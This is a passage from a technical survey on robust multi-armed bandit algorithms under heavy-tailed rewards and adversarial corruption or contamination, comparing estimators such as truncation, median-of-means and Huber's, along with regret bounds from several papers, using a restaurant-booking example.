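The proof compares two problems. In the first, the noodle bar always gives a reward of Δ and the pizzeria always gives 0. In the second, the pizzeria instead gives 2Δ/β with a small probability β, so its mean reward is 2Δ and it is the better choice. A learner that tries the pizzeria far fewer than 1/β times will probably see only zeros in either problem and stay with the noodle bar, losing an average of Δ per round in the second problem. The rare reward also increases u, which loosens the worst-case guarantee, so the proof sets β just large enough for the guarantee to rule out such a loss. The learner must then try the pizzeria on the order of 1/β times even in the first problem, where each visit loses Δ.

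When the variance is finite, the trade-off is F · W² ≥ cT². If the worst-case rate W is √T, the fixed-problem rate F must grow linearly. If F is log T, W must grow as T/√(log T), which is barely sublinear. Making the two rates equal gives T^(2/3) for both. By contrast, according to Genalti and Metelli, a learner that knows rewards are bounded but doesn't know their range can still achieve order √T in both.

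Their algorithm AdaR-ETC reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. It pulls all arms in turn for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to the arm with the highest median-of-means estimate. With two restaurants and a million rounds, the version for finite variance explores for 13,276 rounds. In the booking example, it loses about 660 bookings, compared with about 280 for the simple two-restaurant version of Secure-ETC, which is given the scale and can stop exploring earlier. AdaR-ETC needs ε only to set the length of exploration, so a learner without ε can use the length for ε = 1.

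The table shows the power of T in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| ε | ε and u known | Only ε known | Neither known, exploration set for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Genalti and Metelli prove that no algorithm can improve the last column while keeping the exponent of 2/3 for finite variance. A learner could explore longer to do better at a smaller ε, but its rate at ε = 1 would be worse. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret for all ε between 0 and 1 at once, because for any T there is an ε small enough to make the regret proportional to T.

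### When the data show how heavy the tail is

Genalti and Metelli leave open which additional condition is the weakest that restores the rates for known moments. *Visible Tails* (Do and Nguyen, 2026) proposes an answer based on what a learner can infer from the rewards it has seen. A set of rewards with total probability *p* may not have appeared after about 1/*p* pulls. The best arm's distribution is "visible" if, for every *p* up to some limit *q*, any such set's contribution to the mean is at most a constant *a* times the standard error of the rewards outside the set. A confidence width based on the observed spread can then also cover the contribution of rewards the learner has not seen.

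The earlier reward that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) meets this condition. Its largest 0.1% of values contribute about 0.30 to its mean, and the standard error of the rest is about 0.14 after 1,000 pulls. The largest one in a million contribute about 0.030, and the standard error of the rest is about 0.017 after a million pulls, so the ratio of contribution to standard error stays near 2. The earlier wedding venue that pays 100 with probability 0.1% fails the condition unless q is below 0.1%, because the observed spread is zero until the first payment.

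Do and Nguyen's algorithm VT-UCB takes inputs a and q. For each arm, it leaves out a fixed number of the rewards furthest from a preliminary median (332 for a million rounds) and adds a width based on the rest. If the best arm is visible, VT-UCB's regret has the same order for every ε as it would with known moments. Conversely, if an algorithm limits its exploration to the usual order for finite variance, then for each distribution that fails the condition at the corresponding a and q, there is a problem on which the algorithm's regret grows like a power of T. A version for raw moments covers all distributions with truncated non-positivity, those symmetric about their mean, and shifted Pareto distributions whose tail index is bounded away from 1.

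The learner must still know a and q instead of ε and u. Do and Nguyen prove that if these are unknown, no algorithm has logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm. Do and Nguyen's constants are also very large. For the venue, q would have to be below 0.1%, and VT-UCB would then begin by visiting each arm more than 660,000 times. Even for σ = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, the proven upper bound on pulls of the worse arm in a million rounds exceeds five billion.

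## What happens when heavy tails and a corruption budget combine?

Truncation and median-of-means limit the effect of both false rewards and genuine outliers. But with their usual settings, the number of false rewards they can tolerate does not grow with the amount of data. If the learner knows a limit C on the total alteration, tampering adds only order KC to the regret of an ordinary bandit with K arms, even when tails are heavy. For linear rewards with infinite variance, the best proven bound multiplies C by a power of T, the number of rounds, but that factor may be unnecessary.

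### Truncation

The truncated mean counts any reward beyond its cut-off M as 0, so every reward contributes between −M and M to the sum. Altering m of n rewards therefore shifts the average by at most 2mM/n, however large the false values are.

With a fixed cut-off, this shift would shrink in proportion to 1/n, as it does for bounded rewards. But the cut-off also removes genuine rewards, which can bias the mean by up to u/M^ε. For u = 1, ε = 1 and M = 5, the bias can be 0.2, twice the gap between the noodle bar and the pizzeria. More data does not reduce this bias, so the usual cut-off rises with n, but a higher cut-off also lets in larger false rewards. In the earlier wedding example, the learner ignores a fake bill of 1,500 euros before about the 290th visit and counts it in full after that.

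With the cut-off and the clean width of Bubeck and colleagues, the calculation gives

largest shift from m altered rewards / clean width = m / (2 ln(1/δ)).

This ratio does not depend on n or ε, so at δ = 5%, six altered rewards can shift the estimate by a full clean width whether the learner has 100 rewards or a million. For the plain average of rewards in [0, 1], a shift of one clean width takes 14 altered rewards out of 100, or 136 out of 10,000.

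A learner who knows m can choose a lower cut-off. The bias and the shift are equal at M = (un/(2m))^(1/(1+ε)), and together they come to

2u^(1/(1+ε)) · (2m/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

The table gives this error for 100 altered rewards and u = 1, leaving out random variation.

| Rewards | Clean and altered rewards in [0, 1], plain average | ε = 1 | ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
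| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0028 | 0.025 |

### Median-of-means

One false reward can ruin only its own block's average. To move the median of the block averages arbitrarily far, an attacker has to alter a reward in at least half of the blocks. Bubeck and colleagues use about 8 ln(1/δ) blocks, which is 24 at δ = 5% and 111 at δ = 10⁻⁶. So 12 false rewards are enough in the first case and 56 in the second, even if the learner has a million genuine ones.

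A learner who expects up to m false rewards can use more blocks. The earlier proof chose the width so that each clean block average is too high, meaning it exceeds the true mean by more than the width, with probability at most 1/4. With k ≥ 8m blocks, the attacker can corrupt at most k/8 of them, so the median is too high only if at least 3k/8 clean block averages are too high. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−k/32). To keep this bound at or below δ, the learner also needs k ≥ 32 ln(1/δ).

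Using more blocks leaves fewer rewards in each, which widens the interval. Its width is (12v)^(1/(1+ε)) · (k/n)^(ε/(1+ε)). When k = 8m, the width depends on m/n in the same way as the truncation error, so both methods have the same trade-off between resisting false rewards and estimating the mean precisely.

### Attacking a learner that uses robust means

The tight bounds given earlier on the corruption an attacker needs apply to learners that use plain averages. For Robust UCB, the corruption needed depends heavily on the choice of estimator. Suppose the learner knows only that the second moment is at most 1, and the attacker wants the learner to avoid the noodle bar for a million rounds.

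An attacker can still mislead a learner that uses median-of-means by changing a single early reward. The learner cannot form many blocks from one or two rewards, so its first estimate is just the first reward. Lowering that reward by about 73 is enough, compared with 5.7 for ordinary UCB with σ = 1/2, and the required change again grows only with √(log T). A learner could prevent this by visiting each restaurant 444 times at the start, which allows 222 blocks of two. The attacker would then have to alter at least 111 rewards to control the median.

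With the truncated mean, changing a single reward is not enough, because any reward beyond a cut-off counts as 0. At the end of the million rounds, the cut-off for the s-th reward is √(s/(2 ln T)), or 0.19 for the first reward. If the attacker leaves the pizzeria's rewards alone, he can end visits to the noodle bar soonest by reporting a value just inside the negative cut-off at every visit. Robust UCB still makes about 120 visits before it stops returning, and he has to change the noodle bar's rewards by about 240 in total. Both numbers grow in proportion to log T.

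This protection increases losses when nobody tampers and averages stay close to their means. Robust UCB then loses about 3,000 bookings with the truncated mean and about 16,500 with median-of-means, compared with about 280 for ordinary UCB, which uses the known value σ = 1/2.

### A limit on the total change

The bound 2mM/n assumes a limit on how many rewards the attacker alters. A corruption budget C instead limits the total amount of change. Truncation can then be a poor choice, because a small change can have a large effect. With a cut-off of 1,500 euros, raising a bill by 20 euros, from 1,490 to 1,510, removes 1,490 euros from the sum.

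Clipping rewards to the range from −M to M avoids this problem, because the clipped value never changes by more than the reward itself. The proof by Bubeck and colleagues for the truncated mean also works for the clipped mean, since the bias is still at most u/M^ε and the clipped reward's second moment is still at most uM^(1−ε). If C is known, the interval

4u^(1/(1+ε)) · (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)) + C/n

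therefore contains the true mean with the required probability, even against a strong attacker. Using this width in UCB gives regret of order

Σᵢ (u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) log T + KC.

The corruption term is the same as for bounded rewards and matches the earlier lower bound of order KC for strong attackers. The regret from heavy tails and the regret from tampering add rather than multiply.

An attacker limited by the number of altered rewards can do more damage with heavy-tailed rewards than with bounded ones. In the earlier problem with rare rewards, for ε = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1, one arm gives a reward of 25 with probability 0.8% and the other with probability 0.4%. Erasing half of the better arm's rewards makes the arms look identical. This requires about one erasure per 250 pulls of that arm. A learner who chose the worse arm for those 250 pulls would lose 25 in expected reward. But each erasure uses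 25 units of a corruption budget, so the possible loss per unit is no greater than with bounded rewards.

### Linear rewards

In the linear contextual bandits considered here, each action's mean reward is again the inner product of its d known features with a shared unknown vector θ, but the learner sees a new set of actions in each round. It may never see the same action twice, so it cannot keep a separate average for each one.

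The algorithm fits the parameter θ by regression and calculates an uncertainty s for each action. This uncertainty shrinks as data on similar actions accumulate, and for an ordinary arm with n pulls it is about 1/√n. A false reward for an action with a large s can distort the estimate of θ considerably. Simply widening the confidence interval to allow for this leads to a regret term of order C√T, where C is the corruption budget and T is the number of rounds.

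*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by giving each observation the weight min(1, a/s), where a is a threshold. Tampering can then add at most aC to the estimation error. If the threshold is proportional to √d/C, this addition is of order √d, the same as the error from random noise. For sub-Gaussian noise and a strong attacker, regret is of order d√T + dC up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The learner has to know C, but the attacker may use the whole budget on one reward.

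*Corruption-Robust Variance-aware Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits under Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Yu, Baek and colleagues, 2025) replaces sub-Gaussian noise with noise of finite variance. Its method, GAdaOFUL, extends an algorithm from *Variance-aware robust reinforcement learning with linear function approximation under heavy-tailed rewards* (2023) to rewards that are a nonlinear function of the inner product. The regret is of the same order as for sub-Gaussian noise, and it is lower when the noise has little variance in most rounds. However, the algorithm solves an optimisation problem over all past observations in every round, so the computing time per round grows with t.

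### The algorithm of Tani and Futami

In March 2026, Tani and Futami extended these results to noise with infinite variance in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*. The algorithm requires a bound ν on the noise, meaning that the noise's moment of order 1+ε is at most ν^(1+ε). After each reward, it updates its estimate in three steps:

- It subtracts the predicted reward from the observed one and divides the difference by a scale σₜ. The scale is at least ν and at least of order √(Cs/√d), so it is large when C is large or when the learner knows little about the action.
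- It applies the Huber loss to the result. This loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, so its slope stops growing and an extreme reward can move the estimate only so far.
- It moves its previous estimate of θ a step against the slope of the loss, with larger steps in directions where it has less data. If the new estimate is longer than the known limit on θ, it returns to the nearest permitted vector.

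The last step is a form of online mirror descent. It uses only the latest observation and a running summary of the earlier ones, so the computing time per round stays constant as t grows. The algorithm then chooses the action with the largest sum of predicted reward and a bonus proportional to s, as UCB does. Each observation is weighted by 1/σₜ² in the running summary. When C determines the scale, this weight is of order √d/(Cs), the same as the weight used by He and colleagues.

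The Huber threshold has to rise over time for the same reason as the truncation cut-off. For ε below 1 it contains the factor t^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))), which also appears in the bonus. With a constant ν, regret is with high probability of order

d·T^(1/(1+ε)) + d·T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · max(1, C),

up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 1 this is d√T + d·max(1, C), the same order as for Yu and colleagues. For ε = 1/2 it is d·T^(2/3) + d·T^(1/6)·max(1, C). The table evaluates the powers of T for a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or the factor d.

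| ε | Regret without tampering | Regret per unit of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/4 | 63,000 | 63 |

In every row, the corruption term overtakes the other term at C = √T, or 1,000. A learner who doesn't know C can therefore plan for C = √T and keep the same order of regret for any C up to that amount. The algorithm needs upper limits on both C and the noise bound, according to the abstract of the version published in August 2026, which corrects the preprint abstract's claim that it needs no prior knowledge of either. The algorithm also takes ε as an input.

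### Is the extra factor on C necessary?

No published lower bound appears to show that the corruption term must grow with T when the variance is infinite. The lower bound of order dC from Bogunovic and colleagues contains no power of T. *A Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026), which covers logistic and Poisson rewards, among others, gives a lower bound whose corruption term also contains no power of T.

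The clipped mean shows that the factor is unnecessary for an ordinary bandit, which is a linear bandit with K orthogonal actions. The ordinary bandit's corruption term is KC for every ε.

The proof by Tani and Futami suggests where the factor comes from. The regret in a round is at most about twice the bonus, which is of order √d·g·s, where g is t^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) and s is the scale. In the rounds where C determines the scale, the values of s add up to at most order √d·C, so the regret from those rounds is at most order d·g·C. The scale is large enough to limit the error from tampering to order √d, but the heavy-tailed noise already requires an allowance of √d·g.

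The algorithm could therefore let tampering cause g times as much error. Dividing the part of σₜ² that depends on C by g would do this, and would also reduce the sum of the s values by a factor of g. The corruption term would then be of order dC. A rough check of the proof steps that involve tampering supports this change, but the change would need a full proof. If it holds, a learner who doesn't know C could allow for corruption of T^(2/3) instead of √T at ε = 1/2, with the same order of regret. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

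The first term of the bound may also be too large. Tani and Futami cite a 2025 lower bound by Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson of order d^(2ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε)). For ε = 1/2, this lower bound grows as d^(2/3), while the first term grows as d. Without tampering, Tani and Futami's rate equals that of the algorithm they extend, from *Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits: Huber Regression with One-Pass Update* (2025).

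### Experiments

Tani and Futami compared their algorithm with GAdaOFUL over 5,000 rounds, averaging ten runs. In each round the learner chose from 20 random unit vectors with ten features. The attacker reversed the sign of the chosen action's mean reward until the changes added up to C = 100. A second set of runs had no attacker.

The first type of noise followed a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3. GAdaOFUL and the new algorithm had similar regret whether or not rewards were tampered with, but the new algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster. When the noise instead followed a Pareto distribution with infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly even without tampering. The new algorithm's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds T both with and without tampering, though tampering made it worse.

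The Pareto result is hard to interpret because the noise may not have had a mean of zero, as the theorem requires. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and a shape of 1.5 has a mean of 3. The description of the experiment does not mention subtracting this mean, and its moment bound is for the original distribution. The nonzero mean could therefore explain some of GAdaOFUL's poor performance.

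The attack was also mild, because reversing the sign changes a reward by at most 2, not much more than one standard deviation of the Student noise. The experiments therefore don't test the Huber loss against the very large false rewards it is meant to resist.

They also do not confirm that the theorem is useful at this scale. With the theorem's constants, ε = 1 and the Student noise, the bonus would still exceed 2,000 for every action after 5,000 rounds, although all mean rewards lie between −1 and 1. A practical version needs a much smaller bonus, which the proof does not cover.

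### Bounds with a smaller power of C

Zhao and colleagues have a bound that at first looks much better. Their best-of-both-worlds algorithms have low regret both when loss distributions stay fixed and when they change from round to round. They write ε for the whole order of the moment, so their corruption term C^(1/ε) is C^(1/(1+ε)) in the notation used here. For an ordinary bandit, let

B = Σᵢ (u/Δᵢ)^(1/ε) log T,

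where u bounds the moment and the sum runs over the inferior arms. Expected regret is then of order

B + B^(ε/(1+ε)) · C^(1/(1+ε)).

For finite variance, the corruption term grows only as √C. With two arms, a gap of 0.1, u = 1, a million rounds and C = 10,000, the term is about 1,200, ignoring constants, compared with about 5,200 for ε = 1/2. The corruption term in the linear version has the same power of C.

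This does not contradict the order-C lower bound, because Zhao and colleagues measure regret on the altered losses. They define C through the inequality

regret on altered losses ≥ regret on clean losses − C,

which includes ordinary corruption as a special case. The clean regret can therefore be larger than their bound by C. In the example with finite variance, the limit on clean regret is about 11,200, most of it from C itself.

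The inequality also explains the smaller power. The analysis bounds the altered regret by about B^(ε/(1+ε)) times the clean regret to the power 1/(1+ε). Since the clean regret is at most the altered regret plus C, solving for the altered regret gives the bound above. This bound holds only in expectation, so runs in which the learner does better than the best single arm can offset runs with high regret. The earlier lower bound of order C for altered rewards concerns a loss that occurs with some fixed probability.

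Zhao and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker, who sets the loss distributions before the learner draws an arm. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) shows that a strong attacker can force higher regret than a weak one in linear bandits.

The altered losses must also satisfy the same moment bound as the clean ones. For ε = 1 and u = 1, the attacker could report a loss of 1,000 with probability at most one in a million. Tani and Futami allow a strong attacker to make a single change as large as the whole budget, and they measure regret on clean rewards. Their term in C therefore covers attacks that the bound of Zhao and colleagues excludes.

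## What can be learned when a fixed fraction of rewards is arbitrary?

If each reward is false with a fixed probability α, a learner can reliably find the best arm only when that arm's true mean reward exceeds the others' by more than a certain threshold, which more data cannot lower. If the gap is smaller, tampering can make regret grow linearly. Regret of order log T is possible when the gap is larger, but if false rewards can take any value, the learner needs an estimator that limits the influence of each reward. The threshold is about α for rewards in [0, 1] and much higher for heavy-tailed rewards.

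### Different means, identical data

Suppose α is 1/11, so about one visit in 11 produces a false reward. On contaminated visits, the attacker always reports no booking for the noodle bar and a booking for the pizzeria. The observed booking rates are then 0.6 × 10/11 for the noodle bar and 0.5 × 10/11 + 1/11 for the pizzeria, both about 54.5%.

The site cannot tell which restaurant is better, however long it collects data, because the data would look the same if the two swapped places. So in at least one of the two arrangements, it shows the worse restaurant in at least half the rounds on average and loses at least 50,000 bookings in a million rounds.

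Two clean distributions P and Q can produce the same observed data whenever their total variation distance is at most α/(1−α). This distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn P into Q. To make the observed data match, the attacker contaminates each distribution with outcomes that are more likely under the other.

A corruption budget that does not grow with T causes no such permanent error, because its effect on an arm's average shrinks as the arm is pulled more times.

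The learner also needs to know an upper limit on α. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner cannot construct a valid confidence interval for the clean mean without one. An observed booking rate of 54.5% is compatible with any true rate from 50% to 60% if α is 1/11, but with any rate from 24% to 91% if α is 0.4.

### How large a gap contamination can hide

Let τ = α/(1−α), which is slightly more than α. For bookings, the total variation distance between two restaurants is the difference in their booking rates, so contamination can hide a gap of up to τ. No pair of distributions on [0, 1] allows a larger gap, because moving probability τ across the whole range changes the mean by only τ.

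Rare large rewards make the problem worse. In the earlier wedding example, one party in 100 is a wedding and the mean bill is about 41 euros. At α = 0.01, the site cannot tell whether the weddings are genuine, and if they are all false, the mean is only 26 euros. The standard deviation σ of the bills is about 147 euros, so the difference of 15 euros is about σ√α.

The same construction works for any moment bound. If E[|X|^(1+ε)] is at most u, a reward that occurs with probability τ can be as large as (u/τ)^(1/(1+ε)). It then contributes

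τ · (u/τ)^(1/(1+ε)) = u^(1/(1+ε)) · τ^(ε/(1+ε))

to the mean, and contamination can either fake this contribution or hide it. For sub-Gaussian rewards, a reward with probability α can lie only about σ√(2 ln(1/α)) from the mean, so the hidden gap is of order σα√(log(1/α)).

If the learner knows that rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the total variation distance between two arms with gap Δ is 2Φ(Δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting this equal to τ gives the threshold

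Δ = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−α))),

which is about 2.5σα for small α.

| Clean rewards | Order of the hidden gap | Gap hidden at α = 1% | Contamination that hides a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In [0, 1] | α | 0.010 | 9.1% |
| Normal, σ = 1 | σα | 0.025 | 3.8% |
| Sub-Gaussian, σ = 1 | σα√(log(1/α)) | 0.031 | 3.6% |
| Variance at most 1 | σ√α | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| ε = 1/2, u = 1 | u^(2/3) · α^(1/3) | 0.22 | 0.1% |

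In the last two rows, contamination can hide about twice as much if one arm has rare large gains and the other has rare large losses.

### Plain UCB with and without a limit on false values

When clean and observed rewards both lie in [0, 1], ordinary UCB needs no special protection against Huber contamination. At worst, the noodle bar's observed mean falls to (1−α) × 0.6 and the pizzeria's rises to (1−α) × 0.5 + α. The observed gap is then (1−α)Δ − α, which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds α/(1−α). UCB therefore has regret of order log T whenever the gap is too large for contamination to hide.

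Its regret does increase. At α = 1%, the apparent gap is 0.089, and the earlier limit on pizzeria visits in a million rounds rises from about 11,050 to 13,950. At 5%, the apparent gap is 0.045 and the limit is about 54,600. If only clean rewards are bounded, clipping the observed rewards gives the same result.

If clean rewards are normally distributed and false values have no limit, a much smaller α can mislead UCB. With α = 1%, the attacker can report −20 for every contaminated visit to the noodle bar. This lowers the noodle bar's observed mean to 0.394, so the pizzeria looks better and UCB's regret grows linearly. Any false value below about −9.4 would have the same effect.

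Agrawal and colleagues show this contrast in simulations with three normally distributed arms, with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 1%. They tested IMED, an algorithm based on plain averages that has optimal regret on clean data. Its regret was logarithmic over 10,000 rounds when false rewards were centred between 0.8 and 1, but linear when they were centred at 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best.

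### Why the usual heavy-tail estimators fail

The cut-off in the truncated mean described earlier rises with the number of rewards. For ε = 1, u = 1 and δ = 5%, false values just below the cut-off in 1% of rounds shift the estimate by about 0.39 after 10,000 rewards and 3.9 after a million. Median-of-means fails because its blocks grow with the number of rewards. At the same 1% rate, a million rewards split into 111 blocks put about 90 false ones in each block.

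A fixed cut-off solves this problem. When a share α of the rewards is altered, balancing bias against tampering as before gives a cut-off of order (u/α)^(1/(1+ε)). The total error is then of order u^(1/(1+ε)) · α^(ε/(1+ε)), the same order as the irreducible error.

*On Private and Robust Bandits* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses such a cut-off in an elimination algorithm that also protects visitors' privacy. The algorithm pulls each remaining arm in batches of doubling length and estimates means from the latest batch only. It adds enough Laplace noise to each estimate to hide any one visitor's reward. The cut-off also helps with privacy, because it limits how much one reward can affect the estimate. Formally, changing one reward changes the probability of any sequence of recommendations by a factor of at most e^ρ, where a smaller ρ means more privacy.

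For finite variance, they prove that the worst-case regret of any such algorithm is at least of order

√(KT) + √(KT/ρ) + T√α.

The third term comes from pairs of arms whose observed data are identical, and for general tails it becomes T · α^(ε/(1+ε)). Privacy and contamination add to regret separately. With two arms, a million rounds, ρ = 1 and α = 1%, the first two terms are about 1,400 each and the third is 100,000, ignoring constants. The third term is larger than the first once the expected number of false rewards, αT, exceeds the number of arms.

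The algorithm matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors, plus a term of order K log T / α for the initial pulls needed to make its estimates reliable. This version requires a bound on the raw moment, while another needs only a bound on the variance and a known range for the means. The second version first finds the most common range of rewards and then truncates around it, but its guarantee holds only for α below 13.3%.

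In experiments with five arms and 100,000 rounds, both versions had lower regret than an earlier private algorithm for heavy tails, whose regret rose sharply with contamination. But the attack was mild, because it did not change the order of the arms. The false rewards had a mean of 0, so at α = 10% they lowered the arms' mean rewards from 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 to 90, 67.5, 45, 22.5 and 0. Even a learner using plain averages could eventually have found the best arm.

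### HuberUCB

Basu and colleagues use Huber's estimator. Like Catoni's, it is the value m that solves an equation of the form

Σᵢ ψ(Xᵢ − m) = 0,

but here ψ(x) equals x between −β and β, and stays at −β or β beyond those limits. A small β makes the estimator behave like the median and a large β makes it behave like the average. Catoni's estimator for heavy tails instead increases this scale roughly as σ√n, which leads to linear regret under contamination.

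HuberUCB adds a confidence width to this estimate. It assumes finite variance and requires α to be below 20%, and the learner must know σ and α. Basu and colleagues suggest estimating σ robustly in practice, but they consider α hard to estimate because false rewards may look like genuine ones.

The confidence width includes a permanent term, 2αβ/(p − α), where p is the probability that a clean reward lies within β/2 of its mean. If β is 4σ, the smallest value the theorem allows, then p is at least 3/4, and for α = 1% the permanent term is at most about 0.11σ.

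Skewed rewards add another error, because Huber's estimator then converges to a value that can differ from the mean by up to 2σ²/β. Reducing this bias requires a larger β, which gives false rewards more influence. Setting β to about σ/√α balances the bias against this influence and keeps the total error at order σ√α, but the constants are large. At α = 1%, the regret theorem requires a gap of at least 0.43σ for symmetric rewards and about 1.2σ for skewed ones, even with the best β. By comparison, the gap that contamination can hide in the general finite-variance class is about 0.1σ to 0.2σ.

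When the gaps are large enough, HuberUCB has regret of order log T. It pulls every arm at least a minimum number of times, which grows with log t. For α = 1% and β = 4σ, this minimum is about 115 pulls per arm by round one million. Computing Huber's estimator from all the data in every round is slow, so a second version recomputes it only when the number of rewards reaches a power of two and uses an approximation in between. The regret bound proven for this version is about three to four times higher.

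Basu and colleagues report logarithmic regret for HuberUCB and linear regret for Exp3 and two versions of Robust UCB in simulations with 3% and 5% contamination. They used β between 0.1σ and 1.5σ, but the theorem requires at least 4σ, so the simulations do not test the proven guarantee.

HuberUCB also had an unusual advantage in the Bernoulli experiment. It set β separately for each arm from that arm's clean standard deviation, which nearly determines the mean when rewards are 0 or 1. The two best arms had clean means of 0.99 and 0.97, but 3% contamination changed their observed means to about 0.960 and 0.971, so the better arm looked worse.

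### Medians with enough exploration

Simply replacing the average in UCB with the median does not work, as *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (Guan, Ji and colleagues, 2020) explains. False values can move the median arbitrarily far only if they make up about half the sample, but the first estimate, as with median-of-means, is just the first reward. If the noodle bar's first reward is false and extremely low, UCB never returns there. This happens with probability α, so expected regret is linear even though most runs may go well.

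The med-E-UCB algorithm adds exploration so that every arm is pulled at least b log t times by round t, for a constant b. Once an arm has enough pulls, false rewards are unlikely to make up much more than their expected share. A median-based version of epsilon-greedy needs no extra exploration rounds, because its random exploration already provides order log T pulls. False rewards can be any size and can depend on past data, but the attacker cannot choose which rounds to contaminate.

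For normally distributed rewards, both algorithms have regret of order log T if α is below Φ(Δ/(4σ)) − 1/2, where Δ is the smallest gap. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 1/2, this limit is 2.0%, although contamination can completely hide the gap only when α reaches 7.4%. At α = 1%, the theorem requires b to be at least 20,000, which means about 280,000 pulls of each restaurant in a million rounds.

Much less exploration was enough in simulations, where Guan and colleagues set b = 4. The ten arms had normally distributed rewards with means of 2, 4, ..., 20 and σ = 1. The attacker subtracted up to 1,800 from the best arm's contaminated rewards and added up to 1,800 to those of the other arms. The contamination levels were 12.5%, which satisfies the theorem's condition, and 30%, which does not. At both levels, regret over 100,000 rounds was logarithmic for the two new algorithms. It was linear for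 plain UCB, ordinary epsilon-greedy, Exp3, UCB with Catoni's estimator and UCB with an unprotected median.

Averages that left out the highest and lowest 12.5% or 30% of rewards also did worse. A likely reason is that the trimmed share equalled the contamination fraction, which the actual share of false rewards exceeds about half the time. Even a few remaining values in the hundreds can ruin an average.

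In a test with real radio equipment, a transmitter chose among five channels while a jammer attacked at the same two rates. Over 2,000 rounds, the two median-based algorithms again had logarithmic regret and eventually settled on the best channel. The gaps were large compared with the noise in both experiments, at least 2σ in the simulation and 4σ on the radio channels, so neither experiment tests the methods near the limit.

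### The exact limit for normal rewards

Agrawal and colleagues prove a lower bound for any class of clean rewards. For large T, any algorithm that performs well on every problem in the class must pull an inferior arm at least log T / D times on average under some contamination. D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between a contaminated version of the inferior arm and a contaminated version of an arm as good as the best. This divergence measures how much information one reward gives for telling the two apart.

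For normal rewards with known σ, D is zero for gaps up to 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−α))) and positive for larger gaps. With a gap of 0.1 and σ = 1/2, contamination of 1% reduces D from 0.020 to about 0.013, which raises the leading term of the lower bound for a million rounds from about 690 to 1,080 pulls. At 7.4% contamination, D is zero and no finite number of pulls is enough.

The most harmful false rewards lie in the upper tail of the worse arm's reward distribution and the lower tail of the better arm's, where genuine rewards also occur. Extreme values such as −20 or −1,000 can badly distort plain averages, but a robust learner can discount them more easily than values that look ordinary.

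Large gaps help less than they do without contamination. However far apart the arms are, D cannot exceed (1−2α) ln((1−α)/α), or about 4.5 at α = 1%. At that rate, an arm with three terrible rewards might still be the best one, because there is a one-in-a-million chance that all three are false. Basu and colleagues derive the same limit from Bernoulli rewards.

The algorithm CRIMED uses medians and matches the lower bound for normal rewards as T grows, for any known α below 1/2. In each round it pulls the arm with the smallest index. An arm's index rises with its number of pulls and with the evidence that it is worse than the current leader, after allowing for contamination.

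CRIMED starts by pulling every arm a fixed number of times, about 168 for α = 1% and a million rounds. Agrawal and colleagues believe these pulls are needed only for their proof, and a version that pulled each arm just once at the start did about equally well in simulations. The limit on D may explain this, because it keeps one terrible reward from raising an arm's index above 4.5. The leader's index is the logarithm of its pull count, so it passes 4.5 after about 90 pulls, and the algorithm then returns to the arm.

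Both versions had lower regret than the algorithm of Basu and colleagues in all three settings tested, including one where false rewards came from a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. However, the optimality result applies only when T is very large. With a gap of 0.2σ, the bound for a finite number of rounds is too loose to be useful at any realistic T.

### When the median is not the mean

Medians work for normal rewards because a symmetric distribution has the same median and mean. For skewed rewards, a median-based learner can choose the wrong arm even when nobody tampers. Suppose a restaurant that hosts weddings has a median bill of 25 euros and a mean of 41, while a café always earns 30 euros per visit. The learner chooses the café and earns 11 euros less per visit on average. If the reward is instead 1 for a booking and 0 otherwise, every restaurant with a booking rate above one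 half has a median of 1, so the median cannot distinguish rates of 0.6 and 0.55.

Guan and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that the arm with the highest mean also has a clearly higher median. Agrawal and colleagues expect their approach to extend to symmetric, single-peaked distributions, but leave skewed rewards as an open question.

Best-arm identification raises the same issue. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* that a 2019 paper by Altschuler, Brunel and Malek defines the best arm as the one with the highest median reward. This makes the best arm easier to identify under contamination, but it may not be the arm with the highest mean reward. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the 2019 paper's assumptions exclude discrete rewards such as bookings.

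This work keeps the usual definition and assumes sub-Gaussian rewards. It estimates each arm's mean with a trimmed mean, which removes a fixed share of the highest and lowest rewards and averages the rest. Since contamination leaves an uncertainty of U around each arm's mean, the learner can identify the best arm only if its mean exceeds every other arm's by more than 2U. The attacker may vary the false rewards over time but cannot react to the clean rewards.

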